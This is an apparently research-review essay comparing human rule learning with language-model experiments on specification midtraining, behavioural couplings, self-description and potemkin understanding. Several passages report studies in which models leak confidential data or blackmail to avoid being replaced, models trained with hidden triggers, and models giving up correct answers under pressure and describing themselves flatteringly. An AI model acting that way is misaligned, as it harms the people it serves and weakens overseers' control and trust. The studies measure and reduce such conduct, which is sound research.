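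A stricter test would change the rule after training. Researchers could reward a model for pressing the button with the highest score, then tell it to press the button with the second-highest score. If the model had learned to act on the rule it states, it should follow the new instruction better than a model without this training. If it had learned only the original task, it should keep pressing the highest-scoring button, perhaps even more often than it would have before training. None of these 2026 studies changed the rule in this way.

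## Learning the rule before practising it

The sixth prediction is that learning the rule before practising should help a model, even though it can learn from rewards to press the right button without learning the rule. In Anderson's theory, people who know a rule can interpret it to get some early attempts right, so their practice builds correct production rules sooner.

### What a stated rule does for people

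Light bends as it leaves water, so an underwater target is not quite where it appears to be. In 1908, the psychologist Charles Judd reported that he had explained this to one group of boys but not to another, then had both groups throw darts at a target 12 inches underwater. At first, the explanation made no difference. But when Judd moved the target to 4 inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adjusted much faster.

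Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a more careful version in 1941, with 90 boys and air rifles. Boys who only practised needed about nine attempts to reach the required standard with the target 6 inches underwater, and about six more after it moved to 2 inches. Boys who first read an explanation of refraction, including how depth changes its effect, needed just under eight attempts and then between four and five. The explanation helped, but it saved fewer than two attempts at each depth.

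A rule can help far more if it tells people exactly what to do. In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer had people move a cursor to targets on a screen while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. People told to aim at the neighbouring target hit the right one almost immediately, whereas the others improved gradually. The instructed group then got worse with practice, because an automatic process kept correcting their movements on top of the deliberate correction.

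In these experiments, people could use the rule to decide where to aim. A model trained on demonstrations makes no attempts of its own, because the training data supplies every answer. If learning a rule first helps such a model, it must help in some other way.

### A description that made examples more effective

The closest equivalent for a language model is an experiment by Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about three fictional chatbots, including Pangolin and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described the chatbots' behaviours but contained no examples of them.

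The model and an ordinary GPT-4o then went through the same seven rounds of fine-tuning, each with 50 examples of Axolotl's behaviour that did not mention its name. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each example answer began with vowels, and in the last round more than 90% did. The model that had learned the descriptions used vowel words half the time after four rounds, while the ordinary one took all seven to reach that level, so the model with the descriptions needed about 150 fewer examples.

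This matches the sixth prediction, but it's a single result. GPT-4o mini showed no benefit, and the researchers tested only Axolotl this way because its behaviour comes in degrees. The ordinary model had also received no preliminary fine-tuning. A better comparison would be a model that had already learned about another chatbot, especially since the descriptions had made the first model's answers shorter.

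Imran and colleagues suspected that the model had inferred from the examples which chatbot it was supposed to be. Over the first two rounds, it became more likely to answer "Axolotl" when asked its name. But its behaviour did not pull ahead until the fourth round, when it was already giving that name less often. By the sixth round, it gave the name less often than before it had seen any examples. The model may have identified the chatbot early and then forgotten the name, or the name may have mattered little.

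In either case, the description could have helped the model pick out what the examples had in common. Someone who had never heard of Axolotl might not notice anything odd about an answer in which a third of the words begin with vowels.

People also use prior knowledge to interpret examples. In 1994, Edward Wisniewski and Douglas Medin showed people sets of children's drawings and asked for a rule that separated them. People found different rules in the same drawings depending on what the researchers had told them about the children. A stated rule can therefore help a person see what an example illustrates, as well as guide an attempt.

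### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Some AI companies write a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model learns more from demonstrations of that behaviour if it is first trained on documents that discuss the specification. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents look ordinary, and the model is trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

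The researchers wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One recommended cream cheese over Brie because it is affordable, and the other because it is American. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers about politics.

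Both models received the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations cannot explain the difference between them. The documents seem to have affected how the models generalized from the cheese examples, which is the second of the two jobs. They did not make either model better at choosing cheese.

Li and colleagues then tested a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data. The specification included an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The demonstrations were simple conversations, with no email or tools. Documents and demonstrations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

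The documents also let the models reach the same level of good behaviour with 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. This resembles the human pattern, in which a rule matters most early on and practice eventually makes up for its absence. But the documents may instead have settled an ambiguity that enough demonstrations could settle by themselves.

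Demonstrations can include the reasons for the behaviour they show. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. The researchers produced these examples by adding instructions about honesty, rules and other topics, so the answers may have differed in more than their reasons.

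In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026, with more mixed results. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the model on all four of their safety tests. After weeks of failed attempts, midtraining also helped on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the conversations. Early versions got better at listing the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

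### Did the documents change the lesson?

Documents that praise American products might make a model more pro-American all by themselves. In that case, the cheese conversations would add nothing, and the documents would not have changed how the model learned from them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two possibilities with a simple calculation. If T measures how strongly a model shows the value in question, the documents change the lesson of the examples only if

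(T with both − T with examples alone) − (T with documents alone − T with neither) > 0

The first bracket is what the documents add when the model also trains on the examples, and the second is what they add when it does not.

The researchers repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six models and both values, which gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Only Granite had clearly positive results for both values, though Gemma came close. Llama's result was +0.16 for the pro-American value and −0.04 for affordability. For three of the six models, the copy that had read the pro-American documents was more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them.

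The replication used one training run per condition, and some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. Li and colleagues used four runs and found that the documents worked better with the conversations than without them. Still, a model's opinion of America after such training may not come from the conversations about cheese.

### When 2% of the examples disagree

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about clerks who follow one of these policies, or on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments and tested them on cases in which the two policies would select different crews.

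The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, chose the charter's crew. In the ambiguous examples, both policies lead to the same crew.

| Documents before fine-tuning | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
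| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

When every example was ambiguous, the documents largely determined what the model learned. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the cheapest crew, the model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter mostly stopped following it. It still answered questions about the charter as well as before.

This looks like a serious weakness, and for a developer it is one. But it is roughly what to expect if the documents help a model choose between two explanations of its examples. Treating that choice as a calculation of odds gives

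odds of the charter after training = odds before × P(examples | charter) / P(examples | profit)

Ambiguous examples are equally probable under both policies, so no number of them changes the odds, but each example that favours the cheapest crew shifts the odds towards profit. Suppose the documents made the charter 1,000 times more likely than profit, and each example favouring the cheapest crew is ten times more probable under profit. Three such examples would make the odds even, and the model saw 164. None of its other examples favoured the charter over profit, so a new human clerk might well have drawn the same conclusion.

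Fine-tuning is not literally this calculation, and one other result fits it badly. In another version, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. According to the formula, the conflicting examples should roughly cancel out, so the documents should determine which policy the models learn. Instead, the documents lost most of their influence. Perhaps the models learned a mixture of the two policies, a possibility the formula doesn't include.

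The effect of the documents lasted better in the email test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good demonstrations with bad ones, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% for Qwen2.5 trained on the documents, compared with 65% without them. With 20% bad demonstrations, the rate for the model trained on the documents returned to 67%, about where it had been before any of this training.

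In the last column of the table, where all the examples followed the charter, the model did as well after reading unrelated text as after reading about the charter. This is further evidence that the documents help by resolving ambiguity. The result is also relevant to the sixth prediction, but that prediction is about how quickly people learn, and these are scores at the end of training.

### Descriptions with and without worked examples

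Half of the charter documents contained worked cases, in which a clerk compares several crews and picks one. The rest described the charter's rules in general terms. A document with a worked case is partly a demonstration, even though it looks like a memo rather than a conversation, so a model that reads it has already had some practice.

To measure how much the worked cases mattered, the researchers replaced them with the same amount of descriptive text and trained Gemma 3 12B on the result. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents had included worked cases and 22% when they were unrelated. Description alone therefore provided about a third of the gain over unrelated documents. Even that estimate may be too high, because some of the "descriptive" documents included short illustrations, such as one explaining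 that a crew with three deferrals should come before a crew with one.

Rules and examples also work well together for people. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the statistical law of large numbers through an abstract explanation, worked examples or both. The explanation and the examples helped about equally, and the combination helped most. But an explanation alone gives a person something to apply to a new problem, while most of what the model gained from the charter documents seems to have come from the worked cases.

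The fine-tuning examples all followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew ever decided a case. The researchers also tested the models on cases that depended on the other two rules. GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after reading the charter documents and 19% after reading unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed the worked cases for those two rules from the documents. A person who had read all seven rules and become good at applying five could presumably look up the other two.

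Further practice can make a model less likely to follow a rule that the practice examples don't demonstrate. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, and then on solutions that used only four of its eight special rules. GLM-4.5-Air at first followed the other four rules in 75% of the cases designed to test them. This rate fell to 68% after training on 256 examples and to 50% after 1,024. For Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell from 48% to 25% and then to 9%.

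In ACT-R, practising one production rule does not erase a fact about another. The models may have forgotten what they had read, or they may have learned from the solutions that programs in this language don't use those features, in which case they had again followed the examples rather than the documents.

### Behaviours that come along uninvited

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Couplings* that the documents can affect much more than the behaviour the model practises. This suggests that the documents do more than make practice more efficient.

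The researchers invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of only one of the character's habits. For Ducky, these examples were harmless explanations of science.

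Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone produced the second habit in any of the 100 answers the researchers checked for each character. After training on both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and character. For example, a model that had learned to talk like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships go. It had never practised giving this advice, so the documents cannot have worked by improving its attempts.

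The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a different habit, such as a love of cats instead of owls, the second habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. For the owl-loving character, though, the instructions for writing the documents included a statement that anyone who preferred another animal would not share the character's taste in trees, so some of this selectivity was in the training text. The researchers used only ten questions for each habit.

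Training could link two habits through a third. One set of documents described a character with habits A and B, and another set described a different character with habits B and C. Fine-tuning on A then produced C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together.

The model may recognise Ducky from the examples and then play the whole part, but a looser association between the two habits could have the same effect. Hahm and colleagues found that, without further fine-tuning, an instruction to show the first habit brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. This suggests that the documents had already linked the habits and that anything which activated one could bring out the other.

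Documents can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode, identified by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on examples of dangerous advice, with instructions that put it in that mode. Without the word in its instructions, the model misbehaved 17% of the time on average across six broader tests, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same instructions but not trained on the documents. The first model still learned harmless features of the examples, such as answering in German.

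But the documents had not taught the model a precise rule. When the instructions mentioned "quarantine mode" without the invented word, the rate rose to 37%. Documents that gave the word a harmless meaning, such as talking about baking all the time, also provided some protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that telling the model during fine-tuning that it was a dangerous assistant worked about as well on the broader tests, without any special documents.

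### Whether a rule can guide a model's attempts

The human effect is more likely to appear in reinforcement learning, because the model makes its own attempts. A model that had already learned the rule might find rewarded answers sooner, just as people who knew where to aim hit the target sooner.

Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Gemma 4 that answered without written reasoning on the ambiguous voyages. Reading about the charter raised the share of charter choices by only about 8 percentage points over a model that had read unrelated text. Either policy earned the reward, so knowing the charter didn't help the model earn it. The experiment again tested which policy the model would adopt, not whether knowing a rule speeds up practice.

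Reminders also had little effect on a Gemma 3 27B model fine-tuned on the charter documents. Naming the charter and telling the model to follow it did not noticeably change its choices, although that would be enough for a person who had learned the charter. Putting the charter's full text in the model's context did change them.

The best evidence for something like the human effect comes from a Python 4 rule that programmers must state how much memory each new variable takes up, for instance by writing 16 in brackets before its value. After 256 examples, models that had not read about the language followed this rule in 18% of test cases. Those that had read about it followed it in 34%, 78% and 62%, from the smallest model to the largest. With 1,024 examples, the models without the documents dropped to between 5% and 9%, while the others reached 41% to 85%.

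All the examples followed this rule, so they did not conflict with the documents. The documents may have explained what the number meant, which is hard to guess from a few programs. A stated rule helps a person in the same way. But the documents also included Python 4 code, so the models had already practised writing the number. The researchers did not test documents that explained the rule without code, so it is unclear whether the explanation or the extra practice helped.

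## What saying and doing reveal about each other

The Python 4 models read about a rule before they practised it. Researchers can also have a person or a model practise on examples alone, then ask for the rule. The seventh prediction is that people will struggle to state it, because they cannot inspect a practised skill and report what it contains. Examiners usually infer in the other direction, assuming that a student who can state a rule correctly can also use it.

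### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people controlled simulated systems with how well they answered questions about them. In the best-known system, a sugar factory, the player decides on each turn how many workers to employ and tries to keep the output at a target, such as 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the formula behind the factory, which players do not see:

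P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

P(t) is the output in thousands of tons, W(t) is the workforce in hundreds and P(t−1) is the previous output. Output and workforce both stay between 1 and 12 in these units, and on about two-thirds of turns the program also shifts the output up or down by one. The obvious strategy of keeping the workforce constant fails. If the output is 6,000 tons and the player employs 900 workers on every turn, the output alternates between 12,000 and 6,000 tons, apart from the random shifts.

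Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The practice result supports the seventh prediction. The instruction result is some evidence against the first prediction, that people can apply a stated rule at once.

Instruction improved control when people also talked aloud while they worked, but talking aloud without instruction made no difference. The benefit of combining them looks a lot like the benefit a model gets from writing a rule into its context before it acts.

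Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory well tended to do worse on the questions, in which they were given an output and a new workforce and had to predict the next output. Nine of ten correlations were negative, though only one was clearly different from zero. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two kinds of learning that interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Someone who keeps the factory on target sees the same few combinations of output and workforce, while a worse player sees many more of the 144 possible ones and so has more to report.

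They tested this on 38 students. In the second block of 30 turns, students who were on target more often had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). But a second experiment partly contradicted the explanation. Players whose target kept changing saw more combinations than players with a fixed target (39.5 against 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7).

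The questions also reversed the task. Players started with a target output and worked out how many workers to employ, whereas the questions gave the number of workers and asked for the output. Under the third prediction, some of the difference between doing and saying may therefore come from the choice of questions.

How much people can report depends heavily on how researchers ask. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, review experiments in which people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. In one experiment, people judged 63% of the strings correctly. When the researchers applied only the rules those people had described, they judged 53% correctly, barely better than guessing. But when other researchers had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, the marks accounted for their judgements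 well. A fair version of the seventh prediction is therefore that people can usually do more than they can freely describe, and better questions bring out more of what they know.

### Models that describe what they practised

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) in effect tested the seventh prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned the models on examples that never described the underlying pattern, then asked the models about the pattern without letting them reason in writing.

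In one task, the models learned to predict distances between known cities and five cities given code names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a single distance was little help in identifying a city. GPT-3.5 afterwards named the right city 56% of the time. When choosing a typical local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

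In another task, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, such as one that adds 14 and one that divides by three and rounds down. It could then write a correct definition for most of the simple ones, including x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in pretraining. It did worse with functions that both multiply and add. It was also weak at combining functions, beating the researchers' baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the result of another.

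GPT-3.5 could also work out a function's input from its output, although it had been trained only in the forward direction. This is an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model used what it had already learned about inverting functions, as a person who realises that a machine adds 14 can subtract 14 to find the input.

Some patterns were harder for the models to report. When the training examples came from a mixture of two functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 predicted the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at picking out the two functions from a list, though better than chance. In a task with biased coins, models rarely gave the right bias with confidence. Even so, the researchers could tell from the probabilities in the answers whether a model had trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, and were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5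 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Similarly, in the dispute about people who learn letter strings, the knowledge shows up in a sensitive test but not in a free description.

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its context than after fine-tuning on thousands of them. This reverses the usual advantage of having information in context, but the comparison was uneven because the numbers of examples differed and the model could not reason in writing about the ones in its context. The result still makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned model worked out each answer when asked, using examples it had memorised.

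On this evidence, the seventh prediction fails for models, at least for simple patterns. This may have less to do with skills than with whether a pattern has a familiar name. GPT-3.5 already had words for Paris and for adding 14, so training only had to link a code name to something it could already describe. The sugar factory's formula has no familiar name, and it both multiplies and adds, like the functions that GPT-3.5 struggled to define. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model on turns from the sugar factory and give it the same questionnaire. They could also have people practise "add 14" under a meaningless name, which most would presumably report without trouble.

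### Self-knowledge or a general shift

A model can also describe tendencies it learned from examples. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 with the task about risky and safe choices that Wang's group later reused. No labels marked the risky option, yet the models described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious, depending on their training. A model trained on insecure code could likewise state "The code I write is insecure", an example that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites.

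A person who said this would normally have noticed something about their own work, but a model could say it without having done so. A constant push towards risk, like the one in Gemma, could produce both the choices and the self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that adding a single vector, or very slightly changing the weights, comes close to reproducing the effect, and that the change is specific to one subject area. The model may be adopting a persona for that area instead of using general knowledge of itself.

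A tendency that appears only under certain conditions is a stricter test, because a constant push would not be enough for a model to describe it. Gemma failed this test. After Wang and colleagues trained it to respond to a trigger, it was worse at reporting that it had one than the model without that training. Betley's models had done better on this question, so not all models fail.

Models' self-descriptions also change when further training changes their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training corrected the behaviour. This makes the self-descriptions useful as a warning sign, but their source remains unclear, since a general shift in a model's output would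 change both its behaviour and its self-description.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking a model about somebody else. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine models, three of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. They used nine tests to measure how each model's behaviour varied across situations. In one test, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each school or university subject. Then they had the model predict its own rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour.

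| Information supplied | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
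| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

Answers were more accurate when models had more information, but not when a model was asked about itself. Its answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The only reliable effect of naming the model was to make the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at describing themselves.

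Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour recorded, but the training changed that behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer because that property is present in the pass that produces the answer. But how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations is not present in any single pass.

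That may explain why another experiment had a more positive result. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models have predicted their own responses to single prompts better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on that behaviour. Betley's models only had to report one strong tendency that recent training had given them, which is much easier than knowing on which subjects they give way to pressure.

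People may not have the privileged view of their own reasons that this comparison assumes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their actions using general theories of why people do such things, and that their explanations are no more accurate than an onlooker's guess. A model does something similar when it answers a question about itself by describing AI agents in general.

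### What a correct definition proves

Mancoridis and colleagues examined the assumption behind exams that someone who answers correctly understands the concept. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of such ways, so correct answers to a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out.

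To make this precise, the researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S ⇒ f = f\*

A person who gets the keystone right must have understood the concept. The same questions are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. If a model can define a haiku perfectly and still misjudge what counts as one in ways a person wouldn't, its definition is weak evidence that it understands the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

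"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain constraints, and 40% of the time at editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They were wrong about whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it uses a scale where guessing scores 1.

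The main weakness is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they judge no one who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for the psychology questions, in which models had to spot biases in posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about such posts. Defining a concept is also easier than producing an example under constraints, so the comparison has the same mismatch in difficulty as the children's card-sorting questions.

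Another objection is that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. When the researchers required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, the models' results on ten further questions improved only modestly. This suggests that their errors were scattered and did not come from one consistent misconception.

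Another of their tests doesn't rely on any assumption about people. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did so under 2% of the time. Some inconsistency is normal in people too. They often notice a bad rhyme only when they reread the poem. But the difference between the two models shows that the inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models.

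In a broader version, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that every conflict reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer. This is a mistake, but it could be a slip in counting generations, which people often make even when they know what a cousin is.

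### Verdicts that do not reach the action

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) uses a simpler task in which acting correctly takes one more step. A model reads the history of a game with two buttons, only one of which is worth a point. It learns the results only from a numbered source, such as Source 7. After the fourth round, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt also contains one verified result, which shows whether the source is lying. Two new buttons then appear, and the source reports that one won and the other lost. If the source is lying, the right choice is the one it reported as losing.

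The model judged whether the source was honest in one prompt and picked the winning new button in a separate prompt, answering each with a single letter and no written reasoning. The two Qwen models identified lying sources at least 93% of the time. But in those cases, they picked the right new button only 12% to 20% of the time and otherwise treated the liar's report as true. Llama 3.1 70B did better, at 37% and 44% in the two versions of the situation, but was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

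Some of the larger Qwen model's correct accusations may reflect a general tendency to accuse rather than a conclusion from the verified result. The model also called an honest source a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed and in 58% of cases where the buttons had swapped values.

The separate prompts matter even more. When the model chose a button, its earlier verdict was not in the context, so it had to work out again that the source was lying and then reverse the report, in a single pass. Models often fail at such two-step problems. When the prompt stated whether the source had begun to lie, the Qwen models picked the right button about 99% of the time. Nik Khah did not test whether the models would choose as well after writing the verdict themselves.

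The grid-world cases in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* have the same limitation. The three correct reports that a wall blocked the way came from separate queries, so gpt-oss-20b may not have had them in its context when it walked into the wall.

The paper also measures the gap over 3,194 moves. The researchers estimated from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was, and from its choices how much it valued each position. The gap for a move a is

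R = max E[value of a′] − E[value of a]

where E is the average over the positions the model might believe it is in, and a′ ranges over all four moves. A gap of zero means that no other move looked better by the model's own estimated lights. Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268.

That reduction is hard to interpret. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

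The experiments on the model's written reasoning are more convincing. When given part of its reasoning from a different situation, the model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding one sentence that declared the model's second-choice move correct switched its choice every time if its confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if its confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence rarely changed the choice.

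Correct statements about the grid had much less influence. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model's preference changed from a good move to a bad one, it still answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly. A sentence that names a move can settle the choice directly, while a fact about a wall helps only if the model works out what follows from it.

### Whether explanation and execution are disconnected

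Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that such failures come from the structure of language models. The paper's leading example is the question of whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger, yet it could explain without a mistake how to compare decimals. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and gives three causes:

- A model's representation of a symbol blends all the contexts in which the symbol appeared, so 9.11 may behave partly like a software version number.
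- The parts of the network that produce new values can only approximate exact operations by matching patterns.
- Learning to predict the next token gives a model no mechanism for making an explanation guide the execution.

Only the third claim would make the novice comparison hopeless, because practice could then improve execution without ever connecting it to the stated rule. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. If explanation and execution were separate pathways with nothing to join them, GPT-3.5 could not have learned to define a function by practising only its outputs. The Pangolin experiments showed a weaker connection from description to behaviour, but varied descriptions did change some behaviour. Phone-operating models also became more likely to do what they had planned after training that corrected their actions only when the plan was right.

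Zhang's example also suggests that text in the context guides what a model does next. When Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method, it used 9.9 and 9.11 as an illustration, worked through the digits and got the right answer. It could carry out the procedure when the steps were in its context, but it went wrong when it answered first. Similarly, the Qwen models succeeded after the prompt told them about the liar, and a single added sentence changed what gpt-oss-20b did. Gemma2 27B's gambling choices remain the best counterexample, although making it try every button once removed most of the problem.

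Some of the evidence for separate pathways comes from two-dimensional maps of the models' internal activity, where explanations and calculations appear in different places. Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE, the technique used to make the maps, may not capture all the relevant structure. Even if the separation is real, information could still pass between the two regions.

The claim about exact operations is more plausible, since a network can do only so much arithmetic in a single pass. Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, and regards written steps as a way to work around the limitation rather than remove it. The strength of the claim then depends largely on whether written steps count as part of the model's ability. They normally count for people, so an accountant who needs a pencil for long division is still thought to understand it.
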